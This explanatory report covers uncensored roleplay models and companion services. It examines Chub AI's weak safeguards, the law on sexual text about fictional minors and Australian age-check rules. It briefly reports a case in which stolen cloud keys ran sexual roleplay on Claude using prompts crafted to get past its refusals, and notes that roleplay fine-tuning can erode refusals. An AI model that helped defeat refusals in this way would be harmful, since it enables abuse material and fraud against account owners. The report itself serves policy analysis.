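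One objection to removing all refusals is that it also affects people who had no say in it, such as victims of fraud. An uncensored model may write the pamphlet or the love scene, but Sokhansanj's tests suggest that it will probably help with fraud too. Control of the model also passes to whoever has the file, not to a community that discusses its values and agrees on rules.

If a company makes a bad decision about lawful writing, that is a good reason to want a different rule, but it hardly justifies removing the rules against helping criminals. Bans largely don't work on files already in circulation, as defenders can point out, but a platform still chooses which models it recommends and makes easy to find. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications began rising in mid-2025, months before the surge in new models, as uncensored models became easier to install. Convenience therefore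 seems to matter more than the number of models available.

The earlier version of Sokhansanj's study suggests a compromise in which developers align models with the values of different communities or individuals, so that fewer people feel they need a fully uncensored one. For adult roleplay, that could mean a model that writes explicit scenes between adults but still refuses sexual material about minors or help with fraud. This would not satisfy people who want no limits, and governments could use the same approach to demand political refusals. But it would give most adult roleplayers what they want without the other risks, and Hugging Face could encourage it by ranking roleplay models that behave this way in tests above those that have lost every refusal.

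## Chub AI: a service built on community fine-tuned models

Chub AI, a companion service, used only community fine-tuned models in 2025. It told eSafety that it checked users' prompts on just over half of these models and did not check any model's answers.

### From card library to paid chat

Chub, short for Character Hub, is one of the sites that nyuuzyou copied, along with AO3. It launched in March 2023, according to *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions* (Weiss and Sternlicht, 2024), a Fortune investigation. The founder, who goes by Lore, told Fortune he built it because Character.AI would not "allow certain things".

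At first Chub supplied characters and left users to find a model. 404 Media's *DIY Chatbots Unleash Large Language Models’ Repressed Sexuality* describes how this worked. A user downloaded a picture of the character, whose file also held the card's text, and opened it in a chat program on their own computer. The program could use an access key, a code that identifies the account to bill, to send the conversation to a commercial model. But the models' owners banned people who repeatedly broke their rules on sexual content, and a legal demand from OpenAI forced Janitor AI, a similar site, to run its own model.

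One card maker told 404 Media that he also wrote cards for the characters he played in erotic scenes with other people, to help him with his side of the story.

In July 2023 Chub began selling its own chats, using Meta's new Llama 2. Meta had offered the first Llama only to selected researchers, though it soon leaked. The licence for Llama 2 let companies build products on it, and Lore compared the effect to a gold rush. Chub advertised on its homepage with the line "Banned from OpenAI?" and charged from $5 a month. By January 2024 Lore put Chub's revenue at more than $1 million a year, which would take about 17,000 subscribers at the lowest price.

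The paid service also gave Chub more control. As a library, it could only decide which cards to host, but running the models let it check messages and replies too.

### What Fortune found

Weiss and Sternlicht reported more than 500 scenarios on Chub for text-based sexual roleplay with child characters. They called these scenarios the most popular on the site but didn't explain how they measured popularity. Lore said he did not moderate the text behind the characters but "heavily" moderated the pictures that advertised them. The journalists found that these pictures were often sexually explicit too, including some of child characters.

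When asked about a community that wanted this, Lore said he was disappointed but not surprised. He compared Chub to AO3, which has faced disputes for much longer over the fiction it hosts. The comparison fits Chub's library better than its paid chat, because AO3 stores stories that people have written, while the chat used a model to write the next part of the scene whenever a customer asked.

Lore also argued that such fiction does good if it satisfies people without involving a real child. Jacob Appel, who directs ethics education in psychiatry at Mount Sinai, thought it might protect real children, but said it was too soon for firm conclusions. Paul Bleakley, a criminologist at the University of New Haven, feared that it would make real abuse more likely. The article contains no data that would settle the question. Lore's argument also doesn't cover every such character. Graphika's *Character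 Flaws*, a study of five roleplay platforms in early 2025, found some characters that depicted real people as minors.

Meta's spokesperson called child exploitation "horrific" and said Meta had developed its models with safety in mind. Llama 2's terms prohibit such content, and Meta can revoke a developer's licence or report the developer to the police, but the spokesperson gave no example of Meta doing either. Chub should have been easy to act against, since its founder told journalists which model he used. The founders of seven other uncensored services also said they had used Meta's models.

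Chub had many more such characters by the time Graphika, a company that analyses online communities, studied it. Graphika found 7,140 characters there labelled as sexualised girls and about 4,000 labelled as underage and available for sexual scenarios, though the two groups may overlap. It found just over 100 examples on the four other platforms.

Some of that gap probably comes from the search method. Graphika searched for labels and known terms, but card makers often use alternative spellings or coded language to avoid moderators, so such a search can miss more cards on a stricter platform. Graphika also didn't chat with the characters to test how they would respond. Still, Chub could have used the same labels to find the thousands of cards that Graphika found as an outside researcher.

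Chub would not necessarily have lost its whole audience by removing these characters. Graphika found that roleplayers disagreed about them, and that some on Reddit thought they went too far. Weiss and Sternlicht noted that some uncensored services screened out scenarios involving minors.

### Chub's cards and the stolen cloud accounts

In October 2024, Krebs on Security (2024), a cybercrime news site, reported that criminals were running sexual chatbots on other people's cloud accounts and leaving the owners to pay. The security firm Permiso had deliberately published an access key to one of its own Amazon accounts and recorded what strangers did with it.

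The first attempts in Permiso's experiment came within minutes, but heavy use began only about 40 days later, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. Over two days, someone sent more than 75,000 requests. Almost all were for sexual roleplay, and a small share involved child sexual abuse. The model they used most was Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with prompts written to get past its refusals. The experiment cost Permiso $3,500.

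Permiso suspected a link to Chub because almost every character name in its records also appeared on the site. Chub denied any involvement. It said it ran its own models on its own machines, and that its characters turned up in everyone's chats because it had the largest open library of characters.

People download Chub's character cards to use elsewhere, so a thief with no connection to the company would have left the same names in the records. Ian Ahl, who wrote Permiso's report, conceded to SC Media that the match was "hard to count as hard evidence". Krebs on Security established that somebody was using stolen access to sell sexual chats, but not that Chub was doing so or knew about it.

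In the records, text from Chub's library was probably steering conversations on a model that Chub did not run, where a filter on Chub's own chats could not have worked. Chub could control its library, however. Soon after Krebs on Security began its reporting, Chub removed a section called "Not Safe for Life", for deeply disturbing content. Its statistics page still counted more than 3,000 characters with that tag, so it is unclear whether the cards were also removed.

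### What Chub told the regulator

eSafety asked Chub, Chai, Nomi and Character.AI about their safeguards between July and September 2025, and published its findings in March 2026. Chub had withdrawn from Australia on 1 October, two weeks before the formal notice went out. eSafety's *Key Issues Brief* (2026) explains that the regulator was already dealing with Chub by then and could not be certain that the service would stay away.

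The answers are the companies' own, and eSafety did not test them. Admissions that a safeguard was missing are fairly believable, because a company gains little by making a false admission, but claims that a safeguard was in place deserve more doubt. Chub had no figures on error rates for any of its tools, so even a truthful answer that it used a tool doesn't show that the tool worked.

All of Chub's models were community fine-tuned, and Chub had trained 56% of them further itself. eSafety doesn't give the number of models, but it was probably nine, because the percentages it reports (11, 44, 56 and 89) match one, four, five and eight out of nine.

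eSafety says that Chub fine-tuned 56% of its models, or five of the nine, but checked the fine-tuning data for new CSEA material (material not yet in any database of known abuse) on only "11% of these models". "These models" almost certainly refers to all nine, since 11% of five is about half a model. That would mean Chub checked the data for one model and left the data for at least four of its own fine-tunes unchecked.

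Chub could hardly have inspected everything strangers had put into the models it downloaded, but it did control the data it added. It said it had added nothing new since 2023, so a single thorough check would have covered all of that data. Unlike the other three companies, Chub took the more cautious approach of not fine-tuning on its users' conversations.

Chub checked prompts against a list of banned words and phrases to catch requests for new CSEA material. It used the list on 56% of its models and had no check on the rest. It did not check for self-harm or pornography on any model. Its terms of service did not mention self-harm, and the service did not refer users who wrote about self-harm to sources of help.

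A word list is weak protection in roleplay because the card may already have set the scene, and a user can continue it with a message as ordinary as "go on". A classifier that reads the whole conversation is more likely to detect what is happening. Word lists also block innocent text, as AI Dungeon's players found.

Chub did more about uploaded images. On some models, it checked for known abuse images using a detector from the internet company Cloudflare and a tool of its own. It said it removed any it found, reported them to an enforcement authority and deleted the account. Neither Chai nor Nomi told eSafety that it reported such material to the authorities.

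Chub used no tools to check its models' answers. Instead, it chose models it believed were less likely to produce adult content, but had no way to verify this. That is an odd defence from a service that had advertised "uncensored alternatives". It also doesn't account for the effects of later training. Zhao and colleagues found that roleplay training can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals, and Chub had further trained more than half of its models.

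Testing could have revealed such a change. Chub said it had red-teamed some but not all of its models, meaning it had deliberately tried to make them misbehave. It made no changes as a result of this testing during the three months.

Chub had no staff dedicated to safety. In the same period it confirmed 47 reports of CSEA material, all from specialist organisations and all about drawings. Eight months earlier, Graphika had found thousands of sexualised child characters on the site, defined mainly by text. Chub may have removed some since then, but its enforcement still seems to have concentrated on pictures, as Lore had described in 2024, even though the service mainly sells text.

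### Other people's models and the operator's own choices

The other three companies also used models that they had not made. The percentages in the table are shares of each company's models.

| | Chub | Nomi | Chai | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own models | 0% | 17% | 44% | 33% |
| Community fine-tuned models | 100% | 17% | 0% | 15% |
| No check of prompts for new CSEA material | 44% | 33% | 22% | 0% |
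| No check of outputs for new CSEA material | 89% | 50% | 11% | 0% |
| Safety staff | 0 | 0 | 6.5 | 37 |

The remaining models came from other companies. Chub's 89% covers every model on which eSafety expected output checks, because the rest did not produce text, images or video. (The table leaves out checks for self-harm and pornography because eSafety gives contradictory figures for Nomi's outputs.)

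Character.AI is the most useful comparison because it also used some community fine-tuned models, yet it reported checking prompts on all its models and outputs on all those that needed it. Nomi, by contrast, ran no check for self-harm or pornography on prompts to its proprietary model. So whether a company used its own model or other people's did not determine whether it added filters.

A company that doesn't know how a model was originally trained cannot easily fix that. This affects more than community models. Nomi said that it does no pre-training even for the model it calls its own, so it must also start from weights that someone else trained. Relying on others can also leave gaps after training. An outside partner hosts one of Chai's models and checks the prompts but not the outputs, which accounts for Chai's 11%.

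Company size explains part of the difference. Nomi had seven employees in total, while Character.AI had 37 people working on safety, some of them contractors or part-time. eSafety accepts that small companies may lack the money or skills to red-team every model. But Chub already ran a word list on some of its models, and extending it to the others would probably have cost very little. It had also adopted an outside tool for images, and ready-made classifiers exist for text, such as the OpenAI one that Chai's researchers were using in 2023.

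### What an operator of borrowed models should do

eSafety expects companion services to filter prompts and outputs, regardless of who trained the model. Australian standards also require these services to report CSEA material, whether it is already known or new. eSafety expects checks throughout a model's life, including on any data the company uses for further fine-tuning.

A service like Chub could start by checking each card when it is uploaded. That one check covers every chat that later begins from the card, and Graphika lists individual Chub cards with as many as 109,000 chats. Rejecting a card that fails the check also keeps people from downloading it from that site for use elsewhere.

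The company could then test each model with a range of cards, because testing the model alone would not reflect how people use it. It would need to repeat the test after any further fine-tuning.

Output checks are still necessary because a conversation that opens innocently can become harmful later. They are also the best substitute for knowing what was in somebody else's training data, since they examine the reply itself, however the model was trained. A service for adults would want a classifier that separates sexual material about minors from lawful scenes between adults. The classifier will make mistakes in both directions, so the company needs someone to hear appeals and report real offences, which is hard to do without safety staff.

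These checks intrude on users' privacy, as AI Dungeon's players learned. A company can limit the intrusion by using software for routine checks and having people read only the passages that trigger serious flags.

### What a geographic block achieves

In July 2025, Chub began hiding explicit characters from Australian users. On some searches, it displayed a notice that the law restricted the content and added "Please use a VPN". A VPN can get around the restriction by making a connection appear to come from another country. Chub later withdrew from Australia with a geo-block, which refuses visitors whose internet address appears to be Australian.

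A full block still stops people who arrive out of curiosity and will not bother to look for a way around it, probably including many children. In eSafety's survey, though, only 0.4% of Australians aged 10 to 17 had ever used Chub. That would be about 10,000 children, but the estimate rests on roughly eight of the 1,950 who took part.

The block does not affect cards that people have already downloaded, which work with any model. It does not require Chub to add filters for users in other countries. Australian adults also lose access to the site's lawful fiction.

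eSafety called the withdrawal a positive development, given the gaps it had found. For a regulator whose job is to protect Australians, this is reasonable, because Chub's only barrier to children had been their own statement of their age or an app store's rating. But the companies that stayed had to change their products. Character.AI introduced age assurance and ended chats for Australians under 18. Nomi promised further age assurance and said it had improved its detection of abuse and self-harm material. Chai stopped offering free access to chats in Australia, though eSafety's guide to the app lists a free trial.

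Leaving Australia may be cheaper for a small company with few customers there. The regulator's general safety expectations are not enforceable, but its codes on age-restricted material, which took effect for companion services on 9 March 2026, carry penalties of up to A$49.5 million. According to Reuters' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026), a service that blocks all Australians complies with the new rules. HammerAI, another companion service, told Reuters that it would initially block them. Reuters counted 11 AI platforms that either filtered all restricted content or planned to block the country, and 30 that had taken no visible steps to comply.

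Three AI services that made fake nude images also withdrew in June 2026 after eSafety took enforcement action, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued statement confirming three AI powered nudifying services withdrew* (2026).

Chub may since have restricted content in more countries. RoboRhythms' *Why Chub AI Is Blocking Content*, a blog post from early 2026, describes users in Canada, Britain and New Zealand seeing a similar notice and losing access to adult characters. This is weak evidence because the post relies on users' reports and cites no statement from Chub. In June 2026, Britain announced that it would bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic roleplay, according to CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026).

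A block in one country costs a service like Chub little. If several larger markets adopt similar rules, it would lose more customers by leaving them, and it might be cheaper to pay for filters and age checks.

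## Exposed servers and the law on sexual text about fictional minors

Regulators can press a company to check what its models write, but when people run a model themselves, outsiders almost never see the conversations. In March 2025, the security company UpGuard (2025) came across some of these conversations while measuring how often people misconfigure a free program that hobbyists use to run open-weight models.

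The program can act as a small web server, and it has an optional debugging feature that displays the text sent to the model. The program's documentation strongly advises against enabling this feature in a live system. If an owner enables it and requires no login, anyone who finds the server's address can read the prompts.

UpGuard found about 400 of these servers on the open internet at any one time, and 117 of them exposed their prompts. Of those 117, 50 showed the same stock physics question for testing a model, and 44 showed nothing. A handful held quiz questions, public documents and similar material. Three servers running erotic roleplay, each with a different model, had by far the longest prompts.

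Two of those three were busy. UpGuard recorded what they displayed once a minute for 24 hours, without sending them anything, and collected 952 unique messages. It grouped the messages by their first 100 characters, which usually come from the instructions that set up a scene. This gave 108 scenarios, the longest with 150 messages. Five were sexual scenarios involving children. UpGuard describes both servers as used for erotic roleplay but doesn't say how many of the other 103 scenarios were sexual.

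Two people seem unlikely to get through 108 scenarios in a day, so these were probably small services or machines that a group of people shared. Their operators had apparently not installed a filter that stopped the five scenarios.

### Five scenarios out of 108

Five out of 108 is 4.6%, but that is not an estimate of how many roleplayers write about children. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of all self-hosted roleplay, sampling error alone would allow a true share anywhere from about 2% to 10%. But they came from two servers on one day, and both owners had been careless with their settings. People who self-host because they have something to hide may be more careful, in which case the sample would miss the people of most concern. Or the two servers may have attracted users banned from other sites, which would make 4.6% too high.

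The figure also counts scenarios, not people, so one person could have started all five. Grouping by the first 100 characters merges different scenes that open with the same instructions, and it splits one scene in two if the user edits the opening. UpGuard doesn't say how many messages were in the five scenarios, so they could be a large or a tiny part of the day's traffic.

The servers show that people use open-weight models to create this material. UpGuard also concludes that language models have greatly lowered the barrier to creating it, but has no earlier data for comparison. Written stories of this kind were easy to find long before chatbots. One American website, which later led to an important court case, had more than 25,000 erotic stories in 2019, many of them depicting child abuse, rape or murder. With a model, readers no longer have to find a story or know how to write one, and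 they can take part in it.

UpGuard calls the material "repellant, if not illegal". The doubt is reasonable, because the material contains no real children and no pictures, and its legality depends on the country and on what the person does with the text.

### Why American law separates words from pictures

US federal law defines child pornography as visual depictions only, so a written story cannot qualify. This limit stems from the Supreme Court's reasons for treating such pictures differently from other speech. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court held that states could ban them even when they were not obscene, mainly because making them requires abusing a child and circulating them adds to the harm. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it also allowed states to ban possession at home, to shrink the market.

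Those reasons don't apply to an invented child, so prosecutors have to rely on obscenity law instead. American courts define obscenity with the test from *Miller v. California* (1973), which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen's Guide To U.S. Federal Law On Obscenity* sets out in three parts:

- The average person, applying the standards of the adult community, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex, meaning a shameful or morbid one.
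- By the same standards, it depicts or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way.
- A reasonable person would find that the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

A work is obscene only if it meets all three parts of the test. The test also applies to fiction about adults, but most adult erotica probably fails at least one part today.

Even obscene material has some protection inside the home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a Georgia man's conviction for possessing obscene films, which police had found while searching his house for evidence of illegal bookmaking. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the government could not dictate to someone at home "what books he may read or what films he may watch". Georgia had argued that obscene material might lead to sexual crimes. Marshall saw little evidence for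 this, and compared banning possession of such material to banning chemistry books because a reader might use them to distil spirits.

Computer-generated pictures raised the question of whether the law should treat images of invented children like images of real ones. In 1996 Congress banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct, whether or not it was obscene. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down this ban as too broad in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), partly because it could have criminalized owning acclaimed films about teenagers. Congress responded in 2003 with a law that covers drawings and computer images of invented children if they are obscene.

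The most recent important ruling on AI-generated material came from the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, on 25 August 2026. According to the opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors accuse a software engineer of using the image model Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of sexual images of children and sending some to a minor on Instagram. They concede that none of the images shows a real child. The court threw out the charge of possessing the images at home, because *Stanley* protects private possession of obscene material and the Supreme Court had already rejected each of the government's reasons for an exception. The engineer still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor.

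The judges expressed unease about the result. Judge John Lee, who wrote the opinion, also wrote a separate one inviting the Supreme Court to revisit the subject in a suitable case, and one of his two colleagues joined it. He noted that computer images were much easier to tell from photographs at the time of the earlier decision.

The ruling protects only private possession. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, rejected a challenge from a man whom a jury had convicted of *receiving* obscene anime images. The court held that obscene images have no constitutional protection, whether the children in them are real or fictional.

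These cases give roughly the following picture for federal law.

| Material | Selling it or sending it to others | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Images of real children | Crime | Crime |
| Obscene images of invented children | Crime | Protected, according to the Seventh Circuit |
| Obscene text | Crime | Protected under *Stanley* |
| Images of invented children, or text, that is not obscene | Protected | Protected |

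The case for protecting a transcript at home is stronger than the case for protecting Anderegg's images. Marshall's opinion explicitly mentions books, and two of the government's arguments against Anderegg hardly apply to text. The government argued that realistic fakes make it harder to prove that a picture shows a real child, and waste investigators' time on children who don't exist, but nobody would mistake a roleplay chat for a photograph. It also argued that banning fakes would reduce the market for real images, but a written scene is a more distant substitute for those than a lifelike picture is.

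### Convictions for words alone

The law is very different once text leaves the home. The U.S. Code's *Obscenity* (2018) chapter makes it a crime to use an "interactive computer service" to send obscene writing across state or national borders, or to knowingly receive it that way. A first offence carries up to five years in prison. In 2008 the Fourth Circuit, another appeals court, upheld Dwight Whorley's convictions for drawings, photographs and text-only emails. One judge, Roger Gregory, disagreed about the emails and wondered whether Vladimir Nabokov could have gone to prison for emailing passages of *Lolita*. According to Stanford CIS (2009), the centre for internet law at Stanford, the majority accepted that text can be obscene but did not analyse the emails.

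The case over the website with 25,000 stories led to a more careful opinion. Thomas Arthur ran the site in Texas from the 1990s until 2019. Several thousand authors sent him stories, which he uploaded, and readers paid a subscription for full access. A jury convicted him on nine counts. Five were for stories by other people, three for drawings that authors used as profile pictures, and one for being in the business of selling obscene matter. The judge sentenced him to 40 years.

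In the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Arthur* (2022), both sides agreed that none of the material was child pornography as federal law defines it. The appeals court reviewed every item independently, as courts must in obscenity cases, and found all the charged stories obscene. It described them as almost entirely graphic accounts of sexual violence against children, with very little plot. But it overturned the count based on one simple pencil or charcoal drawing, which it did not consider patently offensive, and sent the case back for resentencing.

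Arthur planned to call only one witness, David Ley, a clinical psychologist who would have testified that the stories had literary and scientific value. The trial judge barred Ley minutes before the trial started. All three appeals judges thought this was a mistake, but two were sure it made no difference to the verdict. The third, James Dennis, would have ordered a new trial because Ley was Arthur's entire defence.

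The government also told the appeals court that everyone who used the site, possibly millions of people, could face felony charges for possessing obscene material. The court reports this in a footnote and gives it as a reason for judges to take particular care. The government's claim is hard to reconcile with *Stanley* for people who only kept stories at home, though readers who downloaded them might still have committed the separate crime of receiving them.

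Neither case involved model-written text, and roleplay would make the *Miller* test harder to apply. Courts must judge the work "as a whole", but it is less clear where the work begins and ends in a chat than in a short story. A chat can run for thousands of messages, with one illegal scene among months of non-sexual story. A prosecutor would want to treat that scene as the work, while the defence would want to include the whole log and perhaps the character card. The choice could decide the case, since the Fifth Circuit relied heavily on the absence of anything but sex and violence.

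### Australia, Canada and England

Because Australia's definition of CSEA material includes text, a companion service there cannot treat a scene as lawful merely because it contains no pictures.

Canada's Criminal Code also covers text, and it restricts private conduct much more than American law does. It applies to written material whose dominant characteristic is the description, for a sexual purpose, of unlawful sexual activity with a person under 18. Possessing such material is also an offence. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban on possession but made an exception for works that a person creates alone and keeps strictly for private use. The exception would protect a diary or a private short story, but it is doubtful that it would protect a roleplay log, because the user didn't write the model's replies.

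In England and Wales, the offences concerning sexual images of children cover photographs, realistic fakes and drawings, but not prose. Prosecutors can bring charges over written fiction under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, which makes it a crime to publish something that tends to "deprave and corrupt" the people likely to read it. Only keeping a story at home is not an offence under the Act.

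The same transcript could therefore be legal to keep in Wisconsin but criminal in Toronto. Someone who fine-tunes a model and releases it worldwide has no single legal rule to follow, which is one reason for a roleplay model to refuse sexual material about minors everywhere.

### Who could be liable

The user is the easiest person to charge, because the user asks for the scene. In the United States, much depends on where the model runs, because the law in this area is concerned much more with movement and sale than with what someone reads. If the model runs on the user's own computer and the text stays there, the case resembles *Stanley*. If the user exchanges messages with a company's servers, it looks more like Whorley's emails, because both sides are moving text through an interactive computer service. Treating these two cases differently would be morally odd, since the user writes the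 same words in both. A model on a rented computer falls somewhere in between, because the user controls it but the text still travels, and none of the rulings described above settles that case.

A companion service faces more legal risk. Arthur went to prison largely over stories he had not written, and a service whose own model writes half of every scene is more directly involved in producing the text than he was. The U.S. Code covers anyone who knowingly produces obscene matter intending to transmit it across state lines, and anyone in the business of selling it. A subscription service that generates such scenes on request could plausibly fit both descriptions.

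The word "knowingly" gives services their best defence. Arthur uploaded every story himself, while a chatbot service generates replies automatically and its staff may never read them. That defence gets weaker once somebody tells the company about the material. After Fortune's journalists asked Chub AI's founder about scenarios with child characters, he could no longer have said that he didn't know about them. A company that deliberately avoids looking could also have trouble persuading a jury that it was ignorant. Still, the law gives services some incentive not to check conversations, because checking creates knowledge, even though a service that wants to stop the material has to check.

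US law may not require a company to report sexual text about fictional minors either. The duty to report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children covers child sexual abuse material, and written fiction falls outside the federal definition of child pornography. In Australia, the service would have to report the text. The Australian rules therefore suit companion services better, since those services deal mainly in text.

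People who fine-tune models are less directly exposed to these laws. A file of weights contains no story, and a model trained on lawful erotica about adults can write many other things. A trainer's clearest risk comes from the training data, because anyone who publishes a dataset containing obscene stories about children is distributing those stories. This risk applies to the makers of community datasets, who often collect erotic writing in bulk without reading all of it, although a prosecutor would still have to prove that they knew about the stories.

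Trainers could also be liable for helping someone else commit a crime. The U.S. Department of Justice says in its guide that aiding or abetting an obscenity offence is illegal. Prosecutors would normally have to show that the trainer meant to help, and making a model that refuses nothing seems too general to prove this. But if somebody trained a model on sexual stories about children and advertised it for writing more of them, the training data and the advertisement would make the intent plain.

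Anderegg's case gives a hint of whom prosecutors charge in practice. The government alleges that he added components to Stable Diffusion that let it depict genitals. Other people may well have made those components, and a company made Stable Diffusion, but the opinion mentions no charges against anyone except Anderegg.

The original developer of a text model is the least likely to face criminal charges. The model has many lawful uses, its licence usually prohibits this one, and several other people may have altered the weights before a user writes the scene. But developers are responsible for the data they train on. Judge Lee mentioned research that found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in a major dataset for training image models, and possessing those images is a crime even at home. A developer of text models faces less legal risk, but anyone could read some of the stories on Arthur's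 site, and at least one web archive has very likely copied material like that.

Of these four, the service is probably the best for the law to focus on. The company running it can read the conversations, makes money from them, and can install a filter without taking lawful fiction away from adults. But many of the servers UpGuard found seem to have belonged to hobbyists, with no company in control.

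### Does fiction prevent abuse or encourage it?

People who defend this kind of fiction often argue, as Chub's founder did, that it substitutes for real images or a real child. According to Judge Dennis's opinion in the Arthur case, Ley would have told the jury that such stories had been shown to benefit some people with paedophilic disorder and could make them less likely to offend.

Ley's view deserves consideration because he has treated people with sexual attraction to children, but the evidence behind it looks less solid. The majority opinion describes the studies in his report as examining the scientific and clinical uses of "narrative accounts of sexual abuse", a much wider category than erotica that could include stories told for quite different purposes. Ley also said he knew of no clinician who had prescribed similar material to a patient. Because the trial judge excluded him, the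 prosecution never cross-examined him in front of a jury.

The Supreme Court's 2002 decision contains a different argument for substitution. The justices reasoned that if buyers found fake images as good as real ones, the fakes would drive the real ones off the market, since few producers would risk prison by abusing a child when they could use a computer. This is a sensible point about incentives, but it isn't evidence of what buyers do, and collectors might want both. Lee raised the further problem that demand for AI images could increase demand for real abuse images to train the models on. Text models aren't trained on pictures, so this objection doesn't apply to them in the same form.

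The government argued in Anderegg's case that AI images could make sex with children seem normal to the people who use them, and that offenders could show them to children as part of grooming. The court cited several cases of offenders using images this way. Text is probably less useful for that purpose, but the argument about normalisation applies to it at least as well. Critics of roleplay can also argue that it lets users rehearse grooming, a concern that hardly arises with pictures. Someone who plays an adult persuading a child character is practising persuasion in writing, and much online grooming is done in writing.

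The court looked briefly at the research and called the results inconclusive. Its footnote, which LAW.co reproduces, is short but shows well why the question is difficult. It cites these findings:

- In a 2021 study by the United States Sentencing Commission, 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing child sexual abuse material had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or during the offence.
- The same commission wrote in 2012 that, according to most social science research at the time, viewing such material does not by itself "cause" people to commit sex offences when other risk factors are absent.
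- Some research had found that, among offenders already judged to be at low risk, how often they used pornography did not appear to predict whether they offended again.

The first figure is weaker evidence for escalation than it seems. It includes conduct that came before the possession offence, so for some people the order may have been reversed. It covers only convicted people, who are unlikely to be typical of everyone who views the material. It also concerns images of real children.

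The other two findings are somewhat reassuring, but only about people with few other risk factors. They don't rule out that sexual material makes people who are already inclined to offend more likely to do so. A harm limited to a small group would be easy to miss in an average, but it would still be serious for the children those people met.

In a 2009 paper that the court quotes, Kevin Williams and colleagues list three explanations for why deviant fantasies and deviant behaviour go together. The fantasies may encourage the behaviour, people may be reliving in fantasy things they have already done, or something else, such as a strong sex drive, may produce both. Under the first explanation, taking away the fiction would protect children. Under the second, the fiction might be a warning sign but not a cause. Under the third, removing it might make no difference. A survey of people's fantasies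 and behaviour at one point in time can't show which explanation is right.

None of the findings in the footnote comes from interactive text. Even Ley's studies of narrative accounts seem to concern stories that a person reads or tells, not scenes in which a character responds. Interactivity could plausibly strengthen either effect. A scene that responds to the user may be a more satisfying substitute than a fixed story, but it may also be better practice for abuse, because the user can replay it until the child character agrees, without the fear or refusal a real child might show.

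Commercial chatbots also differ from books in that a company can choose replies by how long they keep people talking, as Chai did. If a user responds most to scenes with younger characters, this method would favour replies that lead to such scenes unless the company had ruled them out. Someone with a mild or occasional interest could then see more of this material than they had looked for. No study cited in these cases tests whether this happens, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that findings about books or films will hold for chatbots.

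Better studies would need to follow the same people over several years, record their use of text separately from images, and compare people at similar levels of risk. They would also have to count more than convictions, since the police never hear about a lot of abuse. Such research is hard because in some countries participants would be admitting to a crime. Clinics that treat people who are attracted to children and have not offended may be the most realistic place to start.

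To justify punishing private possession of this material, American courts require proof of a much closer link to actual abuse than the government has shown. A companion service doesn't need that proof to refuse to write sexual scenes about children. Such scenes might do serious harm, and its adult customers lose very little without them. The people with the best claim to an exception are those who write about abuse without eroticising it, including survivors such as one of AI Dungeon's players. A filter that blocks every mention of abuse would block their writing, so a careful service would test its filter on that kind of writing too.

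## Age checks in Australia and New York

A service that offers lawful erotica can keep it from children only by checking users' ages. Australia and New York have written detailed rules for these checks. Australia's rules have applied to companion chatbots since 9 March 2026, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027.

In 2026 eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 and found that 8% had ever used an AI companion and 2% had used one meant for adults. Among Australia's 2.5 million children of that age, 2% would be about 50,000. That estimate is based on roughly 39 children, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 35,000 to 65,000. Some children may also have hidden their use, or not known an app's age rating. The most popular companion was Character.AI, which 5% had tried. It filters out sexual content, so the 8% figure is a poor measure of exposure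 to erotica.

Far more children talk to general assistants than to companion products. In the same survey, 79% of children had used an assistant or a companion, and about 43% had used one for what eSafety calls "companion-type purposes", such as talking about feelings or getting advice. That is five times as many as had used a companion product. The category is broad, since it includes advice about physical health, but a law limited to products sold as companions would not cover most of these conversations.

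### Australia: codes now, a general duty later

Industry bodies drafted Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes, and eSafety registered them, which made them enforceable. eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* lists nine codes. Three took effect in December 2025 and apply to search engines, internet providers and hosting companies. The other six took effect in March 2026 and apply to app stores, device makers, social media, messaging and most other websites and apps. According to eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026), the codes focus on images and video but also cover AI-generated material and companion chatbots.

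According to eSafety, a companion service can comply by either stopping its chatbot from generating sexually explicit material or using appropriate age assurance. If it blocks the material, it doesn't have to check anyone's age, but its adult customers lose access to sexually explicit roleplay. Either way, it must offer crisis and mental health information. The maximum penalty of A$49.5 million is for breaching a direction to comply, so a company can avoid it by obeying the direction.

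The eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said in Information Age's *Australians to face age checks on porn sites from March* that app stores must also make sure apps have appropriate ratings and check users' ages before letting them download one rated 18+. Stores had until 9 September 2026 to complete the risk assessment that determines their exact obligations. Apple announced tighter checks in February. Before that, its store enforced age ratings only on devices with parental controls switched on, so a rating was a poor safeguard for the companion services that relied on it.

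eSafety has also told Reuters that it may act against app stores and search engines that lead people to services breaking the rules. This could matter more than fines for a small foreign company. Collecting a penalty abroad is slow, while a company that loses its place in Apple's store loses customers at once.

On 25 November 2026 Australia's parliament passed a much wider law, the Digital Duty of Care Act. It requires online services, including AI chatbots, to reduce foreseeable harm before it happens (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*). Companies must write a risk assessment every year, and users will have to prove their age to reach pornography (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). The law also lets users sue platforms (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users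 sue big tech*).

The codes set out which measures companies have to take. Under the new duty, companies have to work out the risks themselves and provide a safe environment as far as "reasonably practicable", a phrase from the September draft summarised in Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026). A service with few staff could dispute what is practicable for it.

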